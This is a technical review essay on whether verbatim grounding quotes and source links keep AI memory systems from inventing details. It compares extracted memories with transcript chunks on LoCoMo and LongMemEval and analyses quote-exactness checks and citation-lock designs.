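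In one example from LoCoMo, An credits the stored quote with preserving a detail that CogCanvas may have invented. The question is when a woman called Melanie painted a sunrise. GraphRAG found only that she had painted it "last year". CogCanvas answered "8 May 2022", which An describes as the exact date, carried through by the quote field. But Melanie seems to have said only that she painted it last year, in a chat dated 8 May 2023, which supports 2022 but nothing more precise. The day and month look invented, probably by subtracting a year from the date of the chat. An exact quote of her remark could not have contained them, and having a quote field didn't keep them out of the answer.

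An ablation, an experiment that removes one component and leaves the rest alone, would be the most direct way to measure what the quote contributes. In the early ablations, An removed a second extraction pass, the links between records and the reranker, but never the quote field by itself. The latest version adds many controls, including different retrieval methods, judges and model vendors, but still doesn't compare the same records with and without their quotes. On LoCoMo's questions about time, CogCanvas scored 31.2% against 14.0% for plain retrieval. An attributes the lead to the date and quote fields together, and the quote's share of it is unknown.

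This would be a fairly easy experiment to run. CogCanvas doesn't use the quote to compute embeddings, so a researcher could keep the retrieved records the same, delete the quotes from the prompt, ask the same questions again and count the invented details. *Propose, Verify, Commit* (2026), which describes a memory system for conversations among several people, includes a related ablation that switches off the checks that a proposed memory has a basis in the source messages but keeps the other rules for updating the store. This isolates the effect of checking memories against their source, but doesn't test the effect of showing the model the source's words when it answers.

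## Whether the needed words were captured at all

A grounding quote protects only the details that the extracting model recorded. Suppose the user in the deposit example had added in turn 13, "My sister's lending me half." The system might store the deposit memory with an exact quote but nothing about the sister. If the user later asks who is helping to pay, the model has no quote about her to read, so it has to abstain or guess.

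The most thorough test of capture comes from An, and its results reversed the argument of the CogCanvas paper.

### From CogCanvas to verbatim chunks

In January 2026, An reported that CogCanvas answered 34.7% of LoCoMo questions correctly, against 25.6% for plain retrieval. But, as in the planted-fact tests, the two systems differed in more than what they stored, and other parts of a pipeline can greatly affect scores. When An added a prompt for step-by-step reasoning to a basic version of CogCanvas, its score rose from 13.1% to 29.9%. The nine-point lead therefore doesn't show whether storing memories with quotes works better than storing plain text.

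An then put verbatim chunks through the CogCanvas pipeline, and the chunks did far better than the memories the pipeline was designed for. The paper became *Fidelity Before Structure*, with nearly the opposite message. It now tests CogCanvas as one of four configurations (memories or chunks, each with or without links between records).

The experiment changes only what the system stores, which is either CogCanvas's memories with quotes or verbatim chunks. Everything after that is the same, including the search, the reranker, the limit of 15 items per prompt, the answering model (GPT-4o) and the judge (GPT-4o-mini). The main test uses 699 LoCoMo questions that combine several facts, ask about time, or also need general knowledge. The percentages of correct answers were:

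| What the answering model receives | All questions | Several facts | Time | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved verbatim chunks | 43.9 | 35.5 | 50.2 | 47.9 |
| Retrieved memories with quotes | 28.0 | 22.3 | 31.2 | 34.4 |
| The whole conversation | 59.9 | 57.4 | 62.3 | 59.4 |

GPT-4o answered 154 questions correctly only with the chunks and 43 only with the memories, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The answers didn't come from the model's training either, since it got only 2.3% right with no retrieved text. On the shorter version of LongMemEval, it scored 67.4% with the chunks and 45.4% with the memories.

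Two of CogCanvas's apparent strengths disappeared in this comparison. It had led in the planted-fact tests on questions that combine several facts, but on LongMemEval's questions across several sessions, chunks scored 62.8% and memories 34.7%. It had also led plain retrieval on LoCoMo's questions about time, but the chunks in that older comparison lacked clear session-date markers. With the markers and CogCanvas's own search, chunks reached 50.2%.

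Like the planted-fact scores, all of these count wrong answers without separating out the invented ones. The judge is told to mark an answer incorrect if it is wrong, incomplete or irrelevant, or if it doesn't answer the question, so "I don't know" lowers the score as much as a made-up date. The experiment measures how often the answering model receives the information it needs, not how often it invents something when that information is missing. A method can do better on the first and worse on the second, since on LoCoMo's unanswerable questions the chunks led to fewer correct refusals than the memories did.

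### What the controls rule out

The chunks have some advantages that have nothing to do with capture. They are longer, for one thing, so 15 of them filled about 2,100 tokens of prompt while 15 memories filled about 1,200. An repeated the comparison with this and other differences removed:

| Change to the comparison | Chunks | Memories with quotes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.9 | 28.0 | 15.9 |
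| Up to 60 memories per prompt, to match the amount of text | 43.9 | 29.2 | 14.7 |
| Search by embeddings only | 41.8 | 27.5 | 14.3 |
| One extraction call per session | 43.9 | 29.2 | 14.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers, Claude Haiku 4.5 extracts | 53.9 | 33.2 | 20.7 |
| No reranker, session dates on every item, GPT-4o-mini answers | 47.1 | 42.5 | 4.6 |

Giving the memories more room barely helped. A stronger extractor didn't help either, since on three of the conversations (185 questions), memories written by GPT-4o scored 30.3% and those by GPT-4o-mini scored 29.7%. When Claude models did both the extracting and the answering, scores rose for both memories and chunks, but chunks gained more, presumably because a better answering model can do more with a fuller text. None of these models is current. A newer extractor might well choose better, but if the needed words still aren't in the prompt,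 a newer answering model can't recover them.

In the last row, which deserves more attention than An gives it, the same extraction method scored 42.5% in a simpler pipeline and the gap shrank to 4.6 points. An's explanation is that the reranker widens the gap. But in an earlier ablation, removing the reranker lowered CogCanvas's score from 28.6% to 20.9%, so removing it can't be what raised the extracted memories' score to 42.5%. Something else in the simpler pipeline must have helped, possibly the session dates. Whatever the reason, information lost in extraction can't account for the full 15.9-point gap. The smaller gap is also closer to the 3 to 8 points that Yuan and colleagues reported between different ways of writing memories.

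A control with sentence-sized pieces of transcript separates the wording from the length. The pieces hold whole sentences, up to 160 characters, with nothing rewritten or left out. With GPT-4o-mini answering, the results were:

| What the system stores | Prompt tokens per question | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Chunks of 512 characters | 2,127 | 42.8 |
| Verbatim sentences, 38 per prompt | 2,140 | 36.2 |
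| Verbatim sentences, 15 per prompt | 1,010 | 32.2 |
| Memories with quotes | 1,159 | 26.5 |

Chunks beat memories by 16.3 points here. Verbatim sentences of about the same length as the memories beat them by 5.7 points, with slightly less text in the prompt, which is the clearest evidence that extraction itself reduces accuracy. When the prompts are equally long, chunks beat sentences by 6.6 points. This is also a problem for grounding quotes, which are usually a sentence or less, because even a system that quoted every sentence exactly would lose some accuracy by separating each one from its neighbours.

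The controls don't cover small inputs, because the extracting model reads about 40 turns per call and the only alternative An tried was a whole session. Mem0 works through much smaller pieces, which might make it harder to skip things, but An got a similar result with the official Mem0 package. On LoCoMo's 1,540 answerable questions, with GPT-4o both extracting and answering, Mem0 scored 54.7% and verbatim chunks 69.9%. Most of the gap came from dates. Mem0 scored 19.3% on questions about time and chunks scored 59.2%, while the two were only about two points apart on questions that combine facts. The problem therefore isn't limited to CogCanvas, but because Mem0 doesn't store quotes, we can't tell from this result how much they would have helped.

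### Deleting words at random

If missing words cause the lower scores, removing words from the chunks should lower their scores too. An tested this by deleting a random share of the tokens in every chunk and leaving the rest of the pipeline unchanged. With GPT-4o-mini answering, accuracy fell from 43.5% with all tokens kept to 30.8%, 21.2% and 12.2% as more were deleted, and to 8.4% when only a fifth remained.

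That establishes cause and effect within this pipeline, but random deletion is rather unrealistic. It turns "about $400, but check the lease" into something like "about, but the", which no extracting model writes. So An repeated the test with a compression tool from SeCom, another memory system. The tool uses a trained model to decide which words to drop. Keeping every word gave 47.4%, keeping three quarters gave 46.9%, and keeping half gave 36.9%.

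An concludes that accuracy follows the amount of source text that survives. Together, the two tests suggest that which words survive matters at least as much. A tool that chose well could discard a quarter of the words with almost no loss of accuracy, while the first round of random deletion lowered accuracy by nearly 13 points. This is somewhat encouraging for short records with quotes, because a quote can be short and still contain the right words.

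### Where the missing answers were

The January version of the paper attributed 78.8% of the keywords missing from CogCanvas's answers to facts that the extractor had overlooked. That estimate came from reading the answers, which can't show whether the system never stored a fact or stored it and then failed to find it, so An later searched the store.

The search began with 147 questions that the chunks got right and the memories got wrong, even when the memories had as much room in the prompt. It excluded two questions whose answers had no content words, such as "Yes", and 87 whose answers contained words that never occur together in one turn. Most of those 87 answers were dates that a reader has to work out, for example from "yesterday" in a chat dated 8 May 2023. For each of the remaining 58 questions, a program checked whether the answer's words appeared together in any single record,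 either in the memory, its quote or a context field.

| Where the answer's words were | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In no record | 17 | 29.3% |
| Only in a raw-context field | 23 | 39.7% |
| In a memory that didn't lead to a correct answer | 18 | 31.0% |

The middle row is an odd case because its facts were stored by accident. When CogCanvas extracts dates, it also copies the surrounding transcript into a context field, which sometimes contains other facts. For example, the extractor never made a memory of the fact that a woman called Caroline is single. That fact appears only in a context field, where a search for her relationship status would be unlikely to find it. The words are in the store, but they don't work as a grounding quote because there is no memory of the fact to attach them to.

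The system failed to capture the needed words at all in 29% of these cases. If the words have to be in a memory or its quote to count as captured, that figure rises to 69%. In the remaining 31%, the system had recorded the words there, and the failure came later, in the search or the answer.

Word matching can miss a paraphrase or credit a record that contains the right words without stating the fact, so An ran a second check on 145 of the 147 questions, using a language model as a judge. For each question, An gave the judge the stored items closest in meaning to the question and its answer, and the judge decided whether any single item contained enough information. The results cover the 115 questions for which the judge accepted the evidence marked by LoCoMo's annotators. The judge found a sufficient memory for 5 of them, a sufficient stretch of raw context for another 25, and no sufficient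 item among those it was given for the remaining 85.

This is considerably worse than word matching suggested. Word matching had classed 12 of the accepted questions as stored, but 10 of those had no memory that stated the fact. The judge doesn't seem to have been too lenient, since it accepted items from an unrelated conversation for only 2 of 145 questions. It may sometimes have been too strict. It was shown at most 20 items per question, so it would have missed a good record that ranked lower, and it gave no credit when two records answered the question together.

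The 85 questions are 12% of the 699 in the benchmark. If the judge's verdicts are about right, the capture condition held for at most 88% of the benchmark questions. The true figure is probably lower, because the check covered only questions that the chunks answered correctly. If the capture condition holds 88% of the time and each of the other four holds 95% of the time, a quote would protect about 72% of answers, which is an optimistic estimate for this system.

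The extractor tended to overlook feelings, implied facts, and loose references to time such as "a few months ago". It sometimes missed negative statements such as "does NOT want X" and sometimes turned them into their opposite, which invents a detail. A stored quote could expose a reversed preference because the record would contain both versions, but if the extractor missed the preference, there would be nothing to compare.

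An tested an extractor that wasn't allowed to skip anything, by imitating EMem, a memory system that breaks a conversation into small self-contained statements. The extractor was told to cover every utterance and stay close to the original wording, changing little except to replace pronouns with names. It produced about seven statements per turn, compared with about 1.3 memories for CogCanvas. These statements scored 36.5%, while CogCanvas's memories scored 30.2% and chunks 47.4% in the same round of tests. Full coverage therefore closed only about a third of the gap between CogCanvas's memories and chunks. Increasing the limit from 60 to 90 statements per prompt raised the score by only one question.

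### Storing chunks beside the memories

The simplest remedy is to keep the transcript alongside the memories. When An indexed transcript chunks and memories in the same store, the system scored 42.5%, compared with 43.9% for chunks alone and 28.0% for memories alone. The small gap between the combined store and chunks alone could be due to chance. A later run showed the same pattern, with 46.4% for the combined store and 47.6% for chunks alone.

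This shows that the damage comes from replacing the text, not from adding memories. But the memories didn't measurably improve accuracy either. The benchmark doesn't measure how easily people can correct errors, though, and memories may still be worth keeping for that, because a person can look through a list of short facts and fix one much more easily than they can review months of transcript.

With a combined store, the system can answer a question about the sister's loan even though no memory mentions her, as long as the search finds the chunk that contains turn 13. But reading the whole conversation scored 16 points higher than searching the chunks, so much of what verbatim storage keeps never reaches the answering model.

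### TierMem: links from summaries to the full log

Searching the full text for every question is wasteful when a short summary would do. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes TierMem, a system that opens the original conversation only when its summaries aren't enough. In the paper's motivating example, a summary reduces a severe peanut allergy to "dietary preferences", which leaves out the detail needed to tell the user whether a snack is safe.

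TierMem stores the conversation as a log of pages of about 1,000 tokens each, which it never changes. A model writes short summaries of each finished page, and each summary links back to that page. When a question arrives, the system retrieves summaries first, and a small language model called the router checks whether they are sufficient to answer it. If they are, the system answers from them. If not, it opens the linked pages, and if those don't help, it searches the rest of the log, for up to three rounds.

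A link is less precise than a grounding quote, but it leads to the whole page, so the extracting model doesn't have to choose which words to keep. In the deposit example, the page would very likely include any due date the user gave a few turns after the quoted sentence.

Zhu and colleagues compared three policies on LoCoMo's 1,540 answerable questions and on LongMemEval:

| What the system reads | LoCoMo: correct (%) | Input tokens | Seconds | LongMemEval: correct (%) | Input tokens | Seconds |
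|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5 | 260 | 1.2 | 67.8 | 380 | 5.4 |
| Summaries, then the log if needed | 85.1 | 3,980 | 6.8 | 75.2 | 4,895 | 10.0 |
| The log every time | 87.3 | 7,398 | 17.2 | 80.8 | 7,298 | 13.6 |

On LoCoMo, opening the log for 39% of the questions recovered about four fifths of the accuracy the summaries had lost. On LongMemEval, it recovered a little over half.

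The links account for only a small part of the gain. When the researchers removed them and the system had to search the log by keyword, accuracy on LoCoMo fell from 85.1% to 83.6%. Accuracy on the questions where the system opened the log fell from 81.7% to 77.5%. Access to the log without links raised the overall score by about 8 points over summaries alone, and the links added another 1.5. A developer who has to choose would therefore gain more from keeping the full text than from adding links.

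The causes of the summaries' 378 errors are consistent with the survival check. In 41% of them, the retrieved summaries didn't contain the information, and in another 29% they had replaced a specific detail with a general one, such as "Sweden" with "her home country". For a question about which books Joanna had recommended to Nate, the summaries mentioned a fantasy series but not its title. The router detected the omission and opened the log.

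The router caught 71.7% of the cases where the summaries would give a wrong answer and the log a right one, so it missed more than a quarter. Zhu and colleagues found that it often accepted summaries that shared keywords with the question but lacked the specific detail. For example, it might accept "The deposit is $400" for the question "How much is the deposit and when is it due?", even though the due date is missing. This is a serious weakness in a defence against invention, because when the router wrongly accepts the summaries, the answering model has the same incomplete information as in a system with no log.

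### What the extra text costs

People often justify extraction as a way to save money, and it does lower the cost per question. Across the 699 LoCoMo questions, An spent $2.33 on the memory pipeline ($0.13 to extract the memories and $2.20 to answer) and $3.84 on the chunk pipeline, which skips extraction but uses much longer prompts. At those prices, extraction pays for itself after about 55 questions.

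The saving mostly disappears when cost is measured per correct answer. Every 1,000 correct answers cost $11.90 with extracted memories and $12.50 with chunks. An earlier version of the paper put the memories at $14.90 and concluded that extraction was more expensive, but that figure, since corrected, came from a run with deeper retrieval settings.

The result also depends on the price of the answering model. With GPT-4o-mini answering, memories cost $0.27 in total and chunks cost $0.23, because extraction makes up about half of the memory pipeline's cost. At the accuracies in An's tests with that model, 1,000 correct answers cost roughly $1.40 with memories and $0.80 with chunks. Extraction is therefore easier to justify financially when the answering model is expensive and the prompts are long.

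TierMem's savings are clearer, though smaller than claimed. Zhu and colleagues give a 54.1% reduction in input tokens compared with reading the log every time, but this falls to 46% when the router's 584 tokens per question are included. Users will probably notice the 60.7% reduction in waiting time more, as they get an answer in about 7 seconds instead of 17.

TierMem can reduce token use further by writing what it finds in the log into a new summary, linked to the page that supports it. The researchers turned this off for the main results and tested it separately by asking the same LoCoMo questions in three rounds. By the third round, average token use had fallen from 3,958 to 2,419 per question, while accuracy had fallen only from 85.1% to 84.5%. Real users don't repeat all of their questions word for word, so this reduction is close to a best case.

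### Why MemPalace's 96.6% isn't answer accuracy

The best-known argument for storing everything verbatim comes from MemPalace, an open-source memory system from April 2026 that gained more than 47,000 GitHub stars in its first two weeks. It is named after an ancient technique for remembering things by imagining them placed around a familiar building. MemPalace sorts chunks of text into "wings" and "rooms" and stores them without using a language model. It became famous for scoring 96.6% on LongMemEval, which looks like a huge improvement on the 67.4% that An got with chunks.

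*Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (Dey and Viradecha, 2026) explains that MemPalace's 96.6% is a retrieval score. For each question, the system returns five results, and it succeeds if at least one of them comes from a session that contains the answer. A question that needs facts from three sessions therefore counts as a success even if the search finds only one of them. MemPalace's accuracy was about 67.2% when a model had to answer the questions, which the retrieval score doesn't require.

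The palace structure isn't the reason for the retrieval score either. The wings and rooms are labels for filtering a search, and an ordinary vector database (software that searches stored embeddings) gets the same 96.6% with verbatim text and its default settings. Using the rooms to boost results lowered the score to 89.4%. MemPalace's optional compressed format, which its developers first advertised as losing no information, lowered it to 84.2%. The drop with compression again shows that condensing the text makes the right session harder to find.

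MemPalace's developers later removed their comparison tables because they had listed its retrieval score beside other systems' answer accuracy. The same confusion affects the most interesting evidence for extraction. In April 2026, Mem0 released a new extraction method and raised its LongMemEval score from about 49% to 93.4%. Dey and Viradecha list the new score under retrieval and conclude that verbatim storage now has only a modest advantage. But Mem0's earlier published results measured answer accuracy. If the new one does too, Mem0 is far ahead of MemPalace's 67.2%, although the answering models may also differ. Either way, a jump of that size makes it unlikely that extraction has to lose as much as it did in CogCanvas. An's test of the official Mem0 package produced much lower scores on a different benchmark, and no one has yet tested the new method with the same kind of controlled swap.

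## Whether the quote is exact

A language model generates a grounding quote token by token, and nothing in that process forces the quote to match the transcript. A system can therefore find the right passage but drop a word such as "about" when quoting it. This error is worse than a bad paraphrase because anyone checking the memory will take the quote for the user's own words. Exactness is the easiest of the five conditions to check, since a program can compare the quote with the transcript without interpreting either.

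### How often models misquote a text in front of them

The best measurements come from question answering. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, gave fourteen models 222 synthetic medical questions, along with sections from four clinical guidelines. The prompt required a short verbatim quote after each claim. A program then looked for each quote in the section the model named. It ignored differences in capitals, spacing and typographic symbols, and accepted quotes with an ellipsis in the middle.

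For eleven of the models, at least 94% of the quotes passed. All 1,065 quotes from Claude Opus 5 passed, as did all 682 from Gemini 3.8 Flash. The other three were small models, with pass rates of 78.8% (GLM-4.7-Flash), 69.0% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 66.2% (GPT-4.1 mini).

*VetScore* (2026) gives a better idea of what goes wrong. It covers about 12,650 excerpts that six models cited when answering questions from a veterinary service. A string search found the matches, and a language model classified the rest, with 89% accuracy on a hand-labelled sample of 100. In percent:

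| Model | Word for word on the cited lines | Has an ellipsis, or is elsewhere in the source | Formatting differs | Paraphrased | Fabricated or untraceable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.5 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 84.4 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.2 | 15.0 | 1.3 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 71.4 | 18.0 | 1.6 | 7.1 | 1.9 |
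| Mistral Small 4 | 41.5 | 18.0 | 2.7 | 23.3 | 14.5 |

GPT-5.4 copied 94.3% of its quotes character for character in the medical test and 80.2% here, but most of the difference comes from its use of ellipses. The first three columns add up to 96.5%, close to the 97.4% that passed the medical check.

Outright fabrication of quotes is rare except in Mistral Small 4. Paraphrases are the bigger worry for a memory system. If a user says "I think the deposit was about $400" and the system stores "I think the deposit was $400", the stored version might well count as a faithful paraphrase, even though it drops "about".

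*Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (Chen and Ou, 2026) tested quoting from conversations, which neither test above did. Its task is close to memory extraction, as models read ten synthetic interviews and listed each parent's concerns, with a quote for each. The quotes were word for word 95.0% of the time for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 94.4% for Llama 4 Maverick, but only 46.9% for GPT-5.4 and 40.6% for Gemini 3 Flash. The samples are small (GPT-5.4 produced 32 quotes), and the models were asked for the parent's own words but not for an exact copy. GPT-5.4 did much better when the medical prompt required an exact copy, so the instruction probably matters a good deal.

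CogCanvas's prompt asks for an exact quote, but its extracting model was GPT-4o-mini, the predecessor of the model with the lowest pass rate in the medical test. In the planted-fact tests, 93% of CogCanvas's answers contained the reference wording, which suggests that the stored wording was mostly right, but those facts were short, clean statements. An describes no step that compares the quote with the transcript when CogCanvas writes a record. The code is public, so measuring how often the quotes are exact on LoCoMo would take little more than running the extractor and searching the transcripts for its quotes.

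### Why copying fails

Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro often failed to reproduce strings that fitted easily into their context windows. On longer strings, accuracy often fell well below 50%. Their explanation is that a model finds an earlier stretch of text that resembles what it has just written and predicts whatever came next there, rather than keeping count of its position in the source. If the same stretch occurs twice, the model can continue from the wrong one.

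The test strings were deliberately repetitive, and many used only two symbols, so the failure rates don't carry over to ordinary speech. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) found that models copied passages from recent research papers perfectly and made random errors only in harder material, such as scrambled Latin filler text. But conversations do contain repeated phrases. If a user wrote "the deposit was about $400" of one flat and "the deposit was about $650" of another, a model quoting the first remark could conceivably finish with the second amount.

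Models also have trouble deciding where a quote should stop. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce contract clauses, passages from scientific articles, code and random key strings. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 99.2% of the key strings exactly right but only 56.0% of the contract clauses. A key string has an obvious beginning and end, but a model has to work out which lines belong to a requested clause. In one case, a smaller model asked to extract a whole laboratory procedure stopped after the first sentence.

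A quote that stops early is still verbatim, so these scores overstate the misquotation rate. But some errors fell in the middle of a copied passage. They clustered where the model scored the correct token above the next best one by an unusually small margin.

### Checking the quote with a string search

A program can settle whether a quote is exact before the memory enters the store. For the deposit memory, the check would go like this:

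1. Fetch turn 12 from the saved transcript.
2. Normalise the turn and the quote in the same way, by converting curly quotation marks and long dashes to plain ones and reducing runs of spaces to a single space.
3. Search the turn for the whole quote as one unbroken string.
4. If the quote is there, store its start and end positions in the original turn. Counting from zero, "the deposit was about $400" starts at character 8 and ends just before character 34. Then copy those characters from the transcript into the quote field.
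5. If it isn't there, search the other turns, in case the model copied the right words but gave the wrong turn number.
6. If that fails too, reject the quote and ask the model for another. After a second failure, store the whole turn as the quote.

The fifth step is worth including. In *VetScore*, searching the whole source instead of only the cited lines raised DeepSeek V3.2's exact-match rate from 71.4% to 77.0%.

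The last step keeps the check from causing omissions, which would happen if the system discarded every memory whose quote was inexact. A failed search is also a reason to recheck the memory, because the same model wrote both the memory and the quote.

Normalising needs care, because the check can't catch any difference it ignores. The medical study's program ignored capitals, which is harmless in most sentences, but Zhang, Gao and colleagues found a model writing "Ipv" for "IPv" inside a key string, an error that would make a stored password useless. Chen and Ou removed all spaces, which suits Chinese but would make "now here" and "nowhere" identical in English. They also applied NFKC, a standard conversion that turns superscripts into ordinary digits, so a quote with "102" would match a source with "10²".

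A string search is a more reliable way to check a quote than a second language model, and it is cheaper to run. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested GPT-5 on legal citations, some of which pointed to the wrong page of the right case. When GPT-5 accepted a bad citation that came with a verbatim quote, the quoted words were missing from the cited page 92% of the time. In one example, GPT-5 claimed that the case "explicitly says" a sentence about misleading statements, but the cited page was about competition between Atlantic City casinos.

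With a strict search, the exactness factor in the five-condition product is practically 1 for every stored quote. Judging by the medical results, it could be between about 0.66 and 1 without the search, depending on the model.

### Why approximate matching is risky

A strict search rejects quotes over trivial differences, so developers often accept near matches instead. A common measure of similarity, available in Python's standard library, is

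$$\text{similarity}=\frac{2M}{|q|+|s|},$$

where $M$ is the number of matching characters and $|q|$ and $|s|$ are the lengths of the quote and the source text. Suppose the model stores "the deposit was about $4,000". The true and false versions have 26 and 28 characters and share 26, so their similarity is 52/54, or 96%, despite a tenfold error.

Now suppose the user had said "the deposit was, um, about $400" and the model left out the "um". This harmless edit scores 52/57, or 91%, so no threshold can accept the second quote and reject the first. Raising the threshold doesn't help either, especially for long quotes, because deleting "not" and the space after it from a 200-character sentence still leaves a similarity of 99%.

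*Models for minimalist RAG* (2026) includes code that labels a quote "exact" at a similarity of 0.8 or more, so a quote with small changes can be labeled "exact". The code can also label a perfect quote "inaccurate" because it compares the quote with an entire passage. A 26-character quote copied perfectly from a 512-character passage can score at most 52/538, or about 0.10. To reach 0.8, a perfect quote would have to make up at least two thirds of the passage.

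Li and colleagues' evidence cards, which count a span as verified once its match score passes a threshold, may have a similar weakness.

Rules for ellipses can also let errors through. The program in *Verifiable by Construction* splits a quote at its ellipses, ignores fragments shorter than ten characters, and requires all the remaining fragments (at least two) to appear in the source in the same order. The quote "I think the deposit ... $4,000 ... but check the lease" would pass even if the amount were false, because "$4,000" is short enough to be ignored. No model in the study relied on the rule for more than 7.3% of its quotes. A memory system could avoid the problem by forbidding ellipses and storing two separate quotes when it needs two parts of a passage.

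### Letting a program copy the words

Approximate matching is much safer when the program uses it only to locate the likely passage, then copies the transcript's own characters. That way, the "$4,000" in the model's version never reaches the store. LangExtract, Google's open-source library for extracting structured information from text, does the locating part. The model writes an excerpt, and the library aligns it with the source and records its start and end positions. The library also marks approximate alignments, so a developer can treat them more cautiously.

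An older approach controls the model while it writes. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a model with 280 billion parameters that answered questions from web pages. It wrote a claim, a document title and a quote in a fixed template, and while it wrote the quote, the software restricted it to text that matched the document exactly. This restriction raised the trained model's share of exact quotes from about 75% to 100%, but human raters found only 80% of its answers to factual questions both plausible and supported.

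This technique requires control over how the model chooses each token, which developers who use a model through a company's API often don't have. The model also still chooses where each quote starts and stops. Zhang, Gao and colleagues tried a similar restriction on three small models, which averaged 51.6% exact copies with it and 51.9% without it. On contract clauses, the restricted models scored zero because the clauses had to go inside a structured format that the restriction didn't allow for.

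In a simpler design, a program numbers the sentences in the conversation, the model returns the number of the sentence it relied on, and the program copies that sentence into the record, so the model never writes the quote itself. Turn 12 is a single sentence, so the model couldn't cut "but check the lease" from the quote, even if it left those words out of the memory. The program can reject a number that doesn't exist, but it can't detect when the model picks the wrong sentence, and the record would then contain an exact but irrelevant quote.

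Anthropic's Citations feature is close to this design. When developers turn it on for documents they send to Claude, it splits plain text into sentences, and the reply includes the cited text and its position in the document.

Other systems store positions permanently. SurrealDB's *Provenance and traceability* describes an agent memory in which every fact has a source field with the original turn and the start and end characters of the quote. The documentation calls these citations "stored data", in contrast to text that a model writes as best it can, but it doesn't explain what computes the positions. If a model supplied them, they would need checking as much as a quote would, because language models read text in tokens that often span several characters and are poorly suited to working out which character a quote starts at.

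Positions also no longer locate the quote once someone edits or deletes the original message. Storing both the positions and the words takes very little space and lets a program repeat the check later.

### What Agent Zero Memory's citation lock covers

*Agent Zero Memory* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) makes the strongest claim of this kind, that its system "structurally" excludes fabrication. The system turns a user's chats and files into a timeline of events, a graph of people and projects, and a curated set of documents. To answer a question, a language model searches all three and opens the items that look useful.

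The claim rests on a rule called the citation lock. Let $O$ be the set of items that the model opened and $C$ the set that it cites. An answer is citation-locked if

$$C\subseteq O\quad\text{and every claim in the answer has support from some item in } C.$$

If the model can't find such a set, it must abstain.

The software prevents the model from citing an item it hasn't opened, so the model can't make up a source. Whether an item supports a claim depends on meaning, and Zhu and Wu describe no separate check for that. The model could open "The deposit is $400", cite it, and answer "$400, due at signing". The citation would be valid, but the due date would be invented. That answer isn't citation-locked by definition, but nothing in the interface would prevent it.

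The events on the timeline can also be wrong, because a language model writes them. If it invents a detail, a later answer can cite that detail and still follow the rule. The answering model can check the original chat, but the rule doesn't require it to.

Zhu and Wu give a firmer guarantee for the curated documents. They say a fixed procedure produces these documents from the user's own notes, so the two can't differ. But in describing the pipeline, they also list the documents among the outputs of "LLM analysis". Each document has a one-line abstract and an overview above the full text, and it is hard to extend the guarantee to these unless they are also copied word for word.

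The system scores 95.6% on LongMemEval and 93.6% on LoCoMo's answerable questions. These are excellent results, but they don't test the claim about fabrication. Zhu and Wu don't report how many of the 22 wrong answers out of 500 on LongMemEval contained invented details and how many were unnecessary refusals. They also didn't run the system without the citation lock, so its contribution to the scores is unknown.

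## Whether the quote supports the stored memory

A string search can confirm that the user wrote "the deposit was about $400", but not that the stored memory, "The deposit is $400", fairly represents the remark. The excerpt leaves out "I think" and "check the lease", and the memory also drops "about", so the record barely shows that the user was unsure.

### What counts as support

A quote supports a memory when the quote, read in context, is enough to make the memory true, assuming the speaker was right. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, make this more precise by listing everything that has to hold for a memory to be true, including its relations and qualifications. Write $O(m)$ for that list and $E$ for the evidence. Then

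$$\text{supported}(m,E)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } E \text{ supports every item in } O(m)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In their example, "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" needs evidence that the user moved there, that there was a new job, and that the job was the reason for the move. "The deposit is $400" presents the amount as both exact and settled, and turn 12 doesn't support either claim.

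How much general knowledge a reader may add to a quote is partly a choice. The prompt for judging memories in *MemGuard* (2026) allows paraphrases and direct implications but not outside knowledge. Under that rule, "visited Paris" doesn't support CogCanvas's "visited France (Paris)", even if the user did mean the French capital. An's prompt also turns "went to Nuuk" into "went to Greenland (Nuuk)". That addition is harmless, but the record doesn't show which guesses are safe.

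A quote can also be about the same thing as a memory without supporting it. *Manufactured Confidence* compared sentences with "Alice's clearance is admin" using the kind of embedding that many memory systems search with. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, it reports 0.90 for a confident paraphrase, 0.91 for a version with "probably", 0.86 for a sentence giving Alice a different clearance, and 0.78 for "not an admin". A threshold that accepts the paraphrase therefore accepts the hedged version. Embeddings can help find the turn that a memory came from, but their similarity scores don't show whether the turn supports the memory.

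### How an exact quote can mislead

Cutting a quote in the wrong place can reverse its meaning. If a user writes "I don't think the deposit was $400", then "the deposit was $400" is a verbatim excerpt. The same words could come from "Suppose the deposit was $400", or from a joke about how cheap the flat would have to be. Hypotheticals usually contain a marker such as "if" or "suppose", which a longer quote would include. A joke often has no marker, so only the neighbouring turns show that the user wasn't serious.

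A quote can also fail to identify the person a memory is about, because it uses a pronoun or leaves out the subject. An example in CogCanvas's prompt pairs the memory "Caroline moved from Sweden 4 years ago" with the quote "moved from Sweden 4 years ago", which doesn't identify who moved. If the speaker had been talking about Melanie, the extractor could have attributed the move to Caroline, and the quote would have matched the memory just as well.

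That quote also has a relative date, which is only meaningful with the date of the chat. Two memory products in *Manufactured Confidence* handled such dates differently. From a remark that "Alice made admin last Friday", Mem0 stored "around June 19, 2026", and LangMem stored "last week". LangMem's version becomes misleading as time passes. Mem0's doesn't, but nobody can check it against the quote without knowing when the user made the remark. The extraction instructions in *DyadMem* (2026), a memory benchmark, include checking converted dates against the session date. They also forbid inferring that someone is "currently employed" because they have a profession, or that they currently live somewhere because they used to work there.

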